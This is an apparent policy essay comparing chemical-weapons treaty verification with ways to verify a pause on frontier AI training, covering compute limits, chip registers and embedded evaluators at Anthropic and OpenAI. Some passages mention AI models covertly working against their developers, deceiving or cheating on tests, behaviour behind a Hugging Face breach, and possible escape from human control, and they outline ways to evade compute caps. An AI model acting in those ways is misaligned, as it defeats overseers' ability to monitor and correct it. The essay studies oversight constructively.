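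The largest discovery came that May, when inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites in central and coastal Syria. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta and quotes the UN's disarmament chief calling the find "momentous". Syria amended its declaration in June. By August, inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 of the undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

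The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July, although 19 of the 26 problems that inspectors had identified in the original declaration were still open. Under the 2021 decision, Syria had to complete every required measure first, so the members changed that rule. The exchange was probably sensible, since Syria was cooperating and inspectors needed its help, but the members relaxed their one formal penalty before the inspectors had finished.

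A lack of money may now limit the OPCW's work in Syria. Abdulghany puts its additional needs there for 2027 at about €12.3 million. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) warns that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

Syria is the best test so far of whether late inspections can find proof, and the results are mixed. In August 2025 inspectors sampled decaying, buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product. More samples taken in January contained a second agent. The barrels had survived years of war, so a five-day delay would not have erased the evidence in them.

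But portable evidence can disappear before inspectors arrive. According to an OPCW (2026) report, inspectors asked the Syrian authorities to safeguard suspicious items at a military base, then had to postpone their visit because of the fighting. By the time they visited the Aleppo area in late January, 75 undeclared cylinders were missing from the reported location. The Syrian army opened an investigation. If this can happen under a government that wants the inspectors there, a hostile government could presumably empty a warehouse in the time the treaty allows.

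In July 2025, the OPCW's head told the Council that Assad's officials had "continuously, but unsuccessfully, tried to mislead" inspectors (OPCW, 2025). The officials did fail to convince the inspectors that Syria's declaration was complete, but Assad's government kept its bombs and rockets hidden for over a decade. The inspectors knew the figures did not add up but lacked the access to find out why. With so many possible sites, a challenge inspection of any one of them could easily have missed the weapons.

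### Does the unused power deter?

Supporters of challenge inspections sometimes argue that the threat of one is enough to deter cheating, and that a lack of requests may be a sign of success. Nobody can disprove this entirely, because a government that gave up a secret programme for fear of inspection would be unlikely to announce it. The threat may also have led some states to declare more sites.

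The known cases give little support to the argument that the threat of a challenge inspection deters cheating. Syria hid weapons from the day it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the threat of inspection did not stop it from using them. Libya hid shells filled with mustard gas when it joined in 2004. Both governments cheated even though they had agreed to admit challenge inspectors. The threat also becomes less credible each time a serious accusation does not lead to a request, because future cheats can expect the same.

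The other explanations fit different cases. The risk of a wrong accusation fits Iran best, while in Syria members could use other missions instead. Doubts about finding proof probably mattered most to Britain in the case of Shikhany. In all these cases, the accuser would have faced the diplomatic consequences alone, the inspectors might have found nothing, and even a clear finding might have led to no punishment. Better training for inspectors does not change this, but a rule that starts inspections automatically, without an accuser, might.

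### Destroying stockpiles and inspecting factories

Other parts of the CWC get regular use. Eight members declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, and inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. Russia and the United States owned more than nine tenths. Destruction finished 11 years after the treaty's final deadline of 2012, mainly because burning or neutralising nerve agents safely is slow and expensive. But verification was fairly straightforward. The owners wanted to be rid of the weapons and had said where they were, so inspectors could count the shells, weigh the agent and watch it all being destroyed.

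Industrial inspections have the harder task of checking that ordinary factories are not making weapons. They begin with paperwork. The British authority alone contacts about 350 organisations a year for information, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Inspectors then visit a sample of the declared plants, where they also look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

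The OPCW planned 200 industrial inspections a year in 2024 and 2025, down from its usual 241. The agreed budget restores the higher number in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*. About 5,000 sites worldwide are subject to inspection, so on average each would be visited about once every 25 years at the lower rate and once every 21 years at the higher one.

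Inspectors go much more often than average to the few hundred sites that handle the most dangerous chemicals. Most sites, more than 4,000, make common organic chemicals with equipment that a government could convert to weapons production. These plants received 130 of the 200 planned inspections, which gives each a chance of about 3 per cent a year, or roughly one in four over a decade. Under the treaty, no country has to accept more than 20 inspections of lower-risk plants a year, so in a country with 1,000 such plants, the annual chance cannot exceed 2 per cent.

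CWC inspectors visit an ordinary chemical plant about as rarely as inspectors would have visited a declared biological site under the rejected BWC protocol, although CWC inspectors may take samples.

No routine inspection has publicly exposed a secret weapons programme, probably both because the inspected factories follow the rules and because cheats avoid declared sites. The inspections still make it harder for a government to hide weapons production in a large commercial plant, where it would be cheapest, and they give the OPCW practical knowledge of the industry that it could not get from forms.

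### Where the CWC has succeeded

The CWC has been a great success as a way for governments to give up weapons they admit to having. Under it, the United States and Russia destroyed their enormous Cold War arsenals, with enough supervision that each accepted the other's figures. The routine inspections are a more modest success, and they have continued despite political conflict. SIPRI found the OPCW's decision-making bodies highly polarised over Syria and Ukraine, and unable for several years to reach consensus on compliance or the budget, while industrial verification carried on.

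The treaty's record on hidden weapons is poor. In both Libya and Syria, inspectors worked for years under governments that were concealing munitions, and the full extent emerged only after those governments fell. The treaty was then very useful, because Syria's new leaders inherited its obligations and the OPCW had experts ready to send. But members can't count on a government falling. In Sudan they have a named suspect, two reported sites and a government still in power. The negotiators wrote the rules for challenge inspections with this kind of situation in mind.

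## Deciding what a pause forbids and what must be declared

Inspectors can only judge a site against a rule, and the CWC combines two kinds. It bans chemicals based on their purpose, and it requires plants to declare chemicals on its schedules above set quantities. The threshold is one tonne a year for thiodiglycol, the mustard gas ingredient, and 30 tonnes for phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of most other organic chemicals must also report.

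The schedules list what honest firms should report, but the ban also covers chemicals they leave out. No schedule listed Novichok at the time of the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, but using it still violated the treaty. The BWC has no such lists, so an accuser has to argue about what a laboratory intended.

A pause on AI could also begin with purpose, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. The first article of their draft treaty forbids states to develop artificial superintelligence or let anyone else do so. They define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction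 of humanity.

A purpose rule is less useful for AI than for chemicals. An official who orders shells filled with sarin knows what they are for, but a company can train a model to write software and learn only afterwards what else it can do. The draft therefore presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its numerical limits aims at superintelligence. An accuser then does not have to prove intent, but the choice of limits matters more.

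### Measuring a training run

Most proposals set the limit in training compute, which comes from a simple formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that peak achieved × duration

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, which many proposals use as a unit. At 40 per cent of peak, the chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. They reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours (25,000 seconds) and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days (2.5 million seconds). Nvidia's B200, a common chip in 2026 data centres, peaks at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the same arithmetic, so the same number of B200s would take less than half as long.

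| Training compute | 100,000 H100s at 40% | 100,000 B200s at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 31 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 13 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 289 days | 129 days |

The limit therefore determines how quickly inspectors must notice a breach. A large data centre could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within a day, so occasional visits there would be useless without continuous monitoring.

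Training compute has practical advantages as a legal measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, points out that developers can estimate it before a run begins and that outsiders, such as the cloud company renting out the chips, may be able to check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so a rule based on it would not affect most people. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated that 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $104 million in rented chips, including an allowance for bugs and failures (Clark, 2024, *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*). With the same allowance, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $10 million.

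The main difficulty is deciding which computation counts toward a training run. Developers often train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. If the large model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the small one 10²³, the small model's total could be put at either figure. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who wants a ban on the most powerful general AI, would add the two together. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, he counts every computation that could have affected the final model, including the preparation of its data, but leaves out trial models that a person reviewed and discarded. Erben and colleagues would count everything that contributes directly to the model's trained weights, then allow specific exclusions.

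Negotiators would also have to decide how to count operations at different levels of precision. Chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues would count each 8-bit operation in full, so a developer couldn't halve its total by switching to 8-bit numbers. As the distillation example shows, counting rules can change the total a thousandfold.

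### Registers of chips and data centres

A training run leaves little evidence once it ends, so the parties also need to declare the equipment that could perform one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Chips are easiest to count at the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory used with them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China's own supply chain is growing, so inspectors would need access there too.

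Chips that companies have already sold are harder to register. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Owners would have to declare the rest, or governments would have to find them. Even a complete register would show where the chips are but not what they compute.

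Deciding which chips a pause should cover is easier than it looks. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that hundreds of small consumer chips are a poor substitute for one H100 because their connections are slow and their memory is limited. MIRI's *Summary* of the study by Scher and Thiergart notes that ordinary processors are mostly too weak to need monitoring now, but that states will have to adjust the definition of covered chips as training methods improve.

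Data centres are easier to inspect than individual chips because they have an address, a power supply and an operator who can answer questions. But many never train AI, and a minimum size for declaration gives owners a reason to split their chips among smaller buildings. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, share links faster than 25 gigabits a second or work together on a task. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility.

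Under the draft, each government would have 120 days to submit a register of these clusters, listing the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction. These rules resemble the CWC's rules for weapons stockpiles more than its rules for factories, which require states to declare quantities of chemicals but not to account for every drum.

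### Limits on what models can do

A limit on capabilities would target dangerous models directly. It would ban a model that could design a pathogen, however little computation its training took, and allow a huge but harmless one. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows what a model can do until after training, when it may be too late to contain it. Tests can also miss abilities that nobody thought to look for. These objections seem decisive against using capabilities as the only limit, since a developer could break the rule by accident.

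Tests could still help set the compute limit. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest giving models a broad set of tests and adjusting the limit whenever a model reaches a given score with less computation than the previous record. This is a better use of tests, because an imperfect score can still show a trend. The researchers would add a substantial safety margin to the limit until the tests improve.

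Capabilities also matter for the slower pace that Amodei wants. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests several ways to define that pace. One would require companies to use, for example, at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety work whose code and results they publish. That would leave at most 5 per cent for everything else, including developing better models. Regulators would measure capabilities to see whether these shares were working and adjust them if not. Another option would bar companies from using a model to automate AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ends.

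Auditors could check the shares from inside a company without defining a training run. But limiting the share does not limit the total, so a company that doubled its chips could use twice as much computing power for new models. The waiting period avoids this problem, though auditors would have to determine which uses of a model count as AI research when engineers use it for most of their work.

### The thresholds in published proposals

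Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which limit training compute. The bans start at thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Some proposals add a lower tier, in which developers may train a model if they register it or obtain a licence. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from a campaign group, relies on licences for training runs and data centres. The EU's AI Act, which is already law, requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but does not ban training by size.

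| Proposal or law | Training it would ban | Training allowed under conditions | Data centres that owners must report or license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | From 10²² FLOP, with approval and monitoring | Any cluster above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, as an example | No separate tier | No minimum size; a global register tracks chips |
| ControlAI | No ban by size | From 10²⁵ FLOP, with a licence | Above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 100 H100s |
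| Keep the Future Human | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | From 10²⁵ FLOP, with registration | All report their computation; stricter checks from 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, about 1,000 H100s |
| EU AI Act | No ban by size | From 10²⁵ FLOP, with notification and safety duties | None |

MIRI's ban would cover training runs far smaller than those behind the largest models of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could exempt work such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

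The case for caution is reasonable, but a limit this low would stop much harmless work by universities and small firms, which would make the treaty harder to pass. Aguirre's limit, by contrast, would cap future growth but interrupt little of what most developers do now, because a company with 100,000 B200s would need more than four months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A pause that aims to hold capabilities near their present level would need a limit closer to MIRI's.

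The reporting thresholds for data centres differ just as much in the burden they create. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container and draw about 0.1 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw at least that much power. Only 335 to 1,325 draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. Many of these data centres contain no AI chips, so fewer would have to be declared. Even so, ControlAI's threshold could produce more declared sites than the roughly 5,000 industrial plants that the OPCW can inspect, and MIRI's could produce even more.

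Scher and colleagues propose that owners of small clusters move their chips into larger monitored buildings and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. This would leave fewer sites to visit, and chemical inspectors have no equivalent option. Moving chips would not help with owners who refuse to declare their clusters, which become much harder to find below about 10,000 H100s.

### Why a compute limit goes out of date

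Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation required falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slower rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁴ in about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3). At the faster rate, this would take less than 14 months. A treaty's limit on training computation could therefore become too high to be safe before governments finish ratifying it.

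Both rates come from years when researchers could work on anything, so a pause that also restricted research would probably slow the decline. Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general AI more capable and let developers use only approved methods in runs above 10²² FLOP. Some restriction of this kind seems unavoidable for a pause that lasts years. But inspectors would find research much harder to observe than a data centre, and interviewing researchers would achieve little if AI systems were doing most of the work.

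Developers could also spread a run over several sites. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent of peak speed. Fifty such clusters, which would cost about $25 million, could do it in 15 days if the connections between them caused no delay. In practice they would cause some, but training methods that need less communication are improving. The draft forbids this arrangement by counting chips that work together as one cluster, but an inspector who visited one of the 50 sites would find nothing above the size limit.

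Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make it harder to train a large model on them. States could also lower the size above which owners must declare their clusters, or ask internet companies to look for traffic between sites, though a skilled cheater might disguise that traffic.

Existing models create a different gap. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published many of them for anyone to download. A violator could start with one of these and improve it for a fraction of the original cost. Scher and colleagues therefore set a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that predate the agreement. The limit applies to a training run, so negotiators would need to specify that several runs on the same model count together. Otherwise a developer could stop just below the limit and start again.

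A limit on training can also miss capability gains from how a finished model is used, because many models now give better answers if they compute for longer before replying. Erben and colleagues give this as one reason the link between initial training and capability has weakened. Aguirre would therefore also ban running an AI at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. Barnett is less worried about uses that need so much hardware, because the large clusters would be monitored anyway. But that monitoring would need to cover how companies use models as well as how they train them.

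More efficient training is the most serious of these problems because it affects every number in the treaty. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model needs less compute and can be trained on a smaller cluster, until the sites that matter are too small to find. The other gaps need additional rules, but this one requires the parties to keep lowering the agreed limits.

### Who may change the limit

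Older arms control limits could stay fixed. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, and that limit still allows the same size of explosion. A fixed compute limit would be just as clear, and legislators would know what they were ratifying. But it would permit more capable models every year as training methods improve, so it would suit only a short pause.

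The CWC's members can change its schedules without renegotiating the treaty, but they do so slowly. They agreed to add the Novichok agents in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. The delay did little harm because the treaty's ban by purpose already covered those agents. An AI treaty that relied on numerical limits would have no such protection. Over 27 months, progress at even the slower estimated rate would make each unit of computation about 12 times as effective.

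The proposals therefore include faster ways to update the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest regular meetings of an expert panel and point to the EU, where the Commission can update the EU's threshold without a full vote in the European Parliament. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one in which governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. The international agency Aguirre proposes could lower the limit to compensate for better methods or raise it if developers could prove that larger models were safe.

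The MIRI draft has the most detailed procedure for changing limits. Its technical body would propose changes, and in an emergency the body's director-general could impose a new limit immediately. That limit would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and each could veto any change. The technical body would also monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, partly to learn how quickly methods were improving, since companies usually keep their best methods secret.

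Neither government would accept a treaty that let officials shut down its AI industry without its consent, so both will probably join only if they have some form of veto. But a veto favours whichever country wants a looser limit, because if the two disagree, the limit stays the same while the models it permits become more capable.

Negotiators could reverse this by writing yearly reductions into the treaty and requiring both governments to agree before cancelling one. Dividing the limit by three each year would match the lower estimate of progress. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then fall to about 10²² in just over four years. Cuts on that scale would eventually affect ordinary users. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research showing that models well below current thresholds can be dangerous, but that simply lowering the thresholds to cover them would disrupt much harmless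 academic and business work. Automatic cuts would therefore be useful for a few years at most, and they would work best if restrictions on research also slowed the improvement in training methods.

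## Binding AI companies as well as states

A treaty places duties on states, but private companies run most of the clusters that a pause would cover. Article VII of the CWC extends its bans to private companies by requiring each member to forbid in its own law whatever the treaty forbids to states. That law must cover every company on the member's territory. Abroad, it only has to cover the member's citizens, so a company can escape it by moving to a non-member country, although any staff who are citizens of the member state would still be bound.

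Such laws take time to pass and carry out. The CWC took effect in April 1997, and Congress passed the American implementing act in October 1998. The first international inspectors reached American commercial plants in May 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. At that pace, a two-year pause on AI training would end before inspectors could enter any company's facilities.

### Four legal routes into a company

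An inspector needs either the owner's consent or a legal power to enter.

| Route | What it secures | How a company could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | Immediate access, for as long as the company allows it | Withdraw the invitation and accept the bad publicity |
| Contract | Written terms on access and publication, with damages for a breach | Let the contract expire, end it under its own terms, or pay |
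| Licence | Entry as a condition of doing large training runs | Give up the licence and stop training, or move to a country that requires none |
| National law implementing a treaty | Entry for international inspectors, with penalties for refusal | Move to a non-member country, or persuade its government to withdraw |

If a company breaches a contract by denying an evaluator access, a court will usually award the evaluator money rather than order the company to restore access. A contract is stronger when the company needs something from the other party. A chip supplier could require inspections in its terms of sale and stop deliveries to customers that refused them, but the supplier would lose business unless its competitors did the same.

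Licences are stronger, though American ones would face a constitutional problem. The Supreme Court lets officials inspect a business without a warrant only in a few closely regulated trades. In 2015 it listed four: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running car scrapyards. AI is not among them, so a licensing law for AI would probably need a quick way for inspectors to get warrants.

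### What Amodei proposed

So far AI companies have let outsiders in almost entirely through promises and contracts. The embedded evaluators described in Amodei's September essay would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise about the pace of AI development, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

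A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, so the comparison does not fit a voluntary scheme. It better fits Amodei's November essay, which proposes legislation with five elements: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. He would let American states set stricter rules than the federal ones, and companies that complied could still be held liable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points.

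### What Anthropic has put into practice

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, became the first group with employee-like access to Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced this on 15 October and named two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can remove information in set categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

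METR's first large assessment came out in November. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

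A limit on the pace of development would need this kind of measurement, and the range is uncomfortably wide. If a treaty held developers to their earlier rate, the lowest figure would put Anthropic only slightly over the limit and the highest at nearly three times it. The evaluators had months of access and a cooperative host, so more access alone might not narrow the range much.

Other companies could not check the estimate either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment, not just the set categories it described in October, perhaps because the work had begun in August.

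The arrangement did allow open disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### OpenAI's narrower pilot

On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

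METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The other two organisations, Apollo Research and Transluce, have published more of their terms, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively.

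| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Time inside OpenAI | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks, from early December |
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and cheating |
| Limits on publication | OpenAI may request removals; what employees say needs OpenAI's written confirmation or independent proof | OpenAI may request removals; no results on models that only OpenAI uses |

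Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Employees who are not on an approved list can approach Apollo's team, but the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry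 it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has since said that OpenAI narrowed its pilot, and Nightingale researchers warned that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

A first attempt can reasonably start small, but the rule on approved employees is harder to defend because it lets the company know who is talking to the evaluators.

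### How embedded evaluators compare with visiting inspectors

AI companies choose their own evaluators. A visiting inspectorate like the OPCW is more independent of those it inspects. Its member states fund it through dues, and its Director-General picks each inspection team. A state may reject individual inspectors in advance, but not after it has been notified of a challenge inspection.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and holds no power that Anthropic can't take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in the same building as some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client would have to step aside. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that some evaluators have also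 been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long warned of catastrophe from AI.

METR has since answered part of this criticism by taking no payment for the November assessment and publicly contradicting its host. Staffing may also improve, since Anthropic expects that it and Accenture will each invest at least $1 billion over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). But Anthropic pays Accenture, and Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic concedes pooled or government funding would be better. Gyges is right that the evaluators' power is revocable, and only a law can change that.

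Embedded evaluators can investigate in more depth than visiting inspectors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A challenge inspection lasts 84 hours, while an evaluator based at the company can return to a discrepancy for months, as UNSCOM did in Iraq. Staff may also confide in someone they see every day. Defectors exposed much of the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes, so those verifying a pause would lose a great deal of information if companies controlled staff's conversations with evaluators.

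The weak point of embedded evaluators is coverage, because they see only the companies that admit them. Even those companies could carry out a large run on rented chips or at a subsidiary where no evaluator works. Embedded evaluators are best suited to the few developers capable of the largest runs. Visiting inspectors would have to cover everyone else, as well as any undeclared sites.

Some researchers think it is too early to talk about verification. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies rarely make standard safety claims that outsiders could prove or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would partly address this by having developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators would then try to disprove. Cotra's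 objection applies strongly to a promise to develop AI "safely" but much less to a cap on training compute, since a company's total either exceeds the cap or does not.

### Antitrust law

A company can invite an evaluator on its own, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with competitors to slow down. Axios reported that the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" said "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. Yet competition law exists largely to preserve that pressure. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and customers who prove a violation can collect three times their losses.

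On 18 September, six days after Altman's promise, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

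An antitrust case based only on public statements looks weak, because executives can hold the same opinion without having agreed on anything. But offering to slow down if others do is legally riskier than stating an opinion. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had told investors the terms on which the company would end a price war. A pact to train fewer or smaller models would be riskier still. Courts treat agreements to limit output as typical cartel behaviour, and in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure.

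Companies may lawfully lobby together for a limit that the government then imposes. Congress could also exempt an agreement between them from antitrust law, and the Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements that give participants a defence against antitrust claims. *AI & Antitrust*, published by the US Chamber of Commerce in November, found that most of the experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test methods and incident reports, but it would be a weak legal basis for a pause that denied customers better models worth billions of dollars, so the limit itself should come from a law or treaty.

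### Companies that stay out and cloud providers

If a pause were voluntary, companies that refused to join would take customers and staff from those that stopped, and a pause among American companies would leave out the Chinese ones. A national law solves this problem within a country. To put pressure on countries outside a treaty, its members could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's restrictions on trade with non-members and refuse to sell them chips. This would work only while non-members had no good supply of their own.

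Cloud computing raises the separate problem of deciding who is responsible for a training run, because one company owns the chips and another rents them to train a model. The owner knows who the customer is, how many chips it has rented and for how long, but usually not what it is computing. The customer also knows what it is computing, but has a stronger motive to lie.

The simplest solution is to make both the provider and the customer report. If a provider bills a customer for 10,000 H100s for 30 days, the customer has used 7.2 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that comes to about 10²⁵ FLOP. If the customer has declared only a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take about three days, inspectors can ask what the chips did for the other 27. The customer might have a good answer, such as serving a finished model to users, but would need records to support it.

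One authority must collect all the reports, since a customer could otherwise rent from five providers and stay below the reporting threshold at each. Providers would also have to verify their customers' identities. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report certain large training runs. The proposal did not cover American customers, whose runs a pause would also have to cover.

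Cloud providers have their own interests in what their customers train. Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic and own part of it, and Google also trains competing models. Inspectors should therefore be able to audit a provider's records, and a provider that hides a customer's training run should face the same penalties as the customer.

### What public authorities can already inspect

The European Commission has the strongest powers in the West. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including those from American companies that sell in the EU. Under Articles 91 to 93 it can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. An evaluation can include access to source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide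 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers would only partly serve a pause. The Act regulates models on the European market and exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches that market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a run will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, which could be before training ends. But a developer that planned to keep the model for internal research could argue that it did not have to notify. Article 92 provides for access to the model, but not explicitly for entry to a data centre. A company can also escape the Act by leaving the European market, though few would readily give up that revenue.

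China's rules have a similar gap. Its 2023 measures on generative AI let officials inspect services and require providers to explain their training data and algorithms, but exempt developers that don't offer a service to the Chinese public.

American authorities depend mostly on companies' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the American and British government institutes that test AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not give the state a right to enter their premises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with the Californian and European laws, covers models the company has released but only some risks from models it uses internally.

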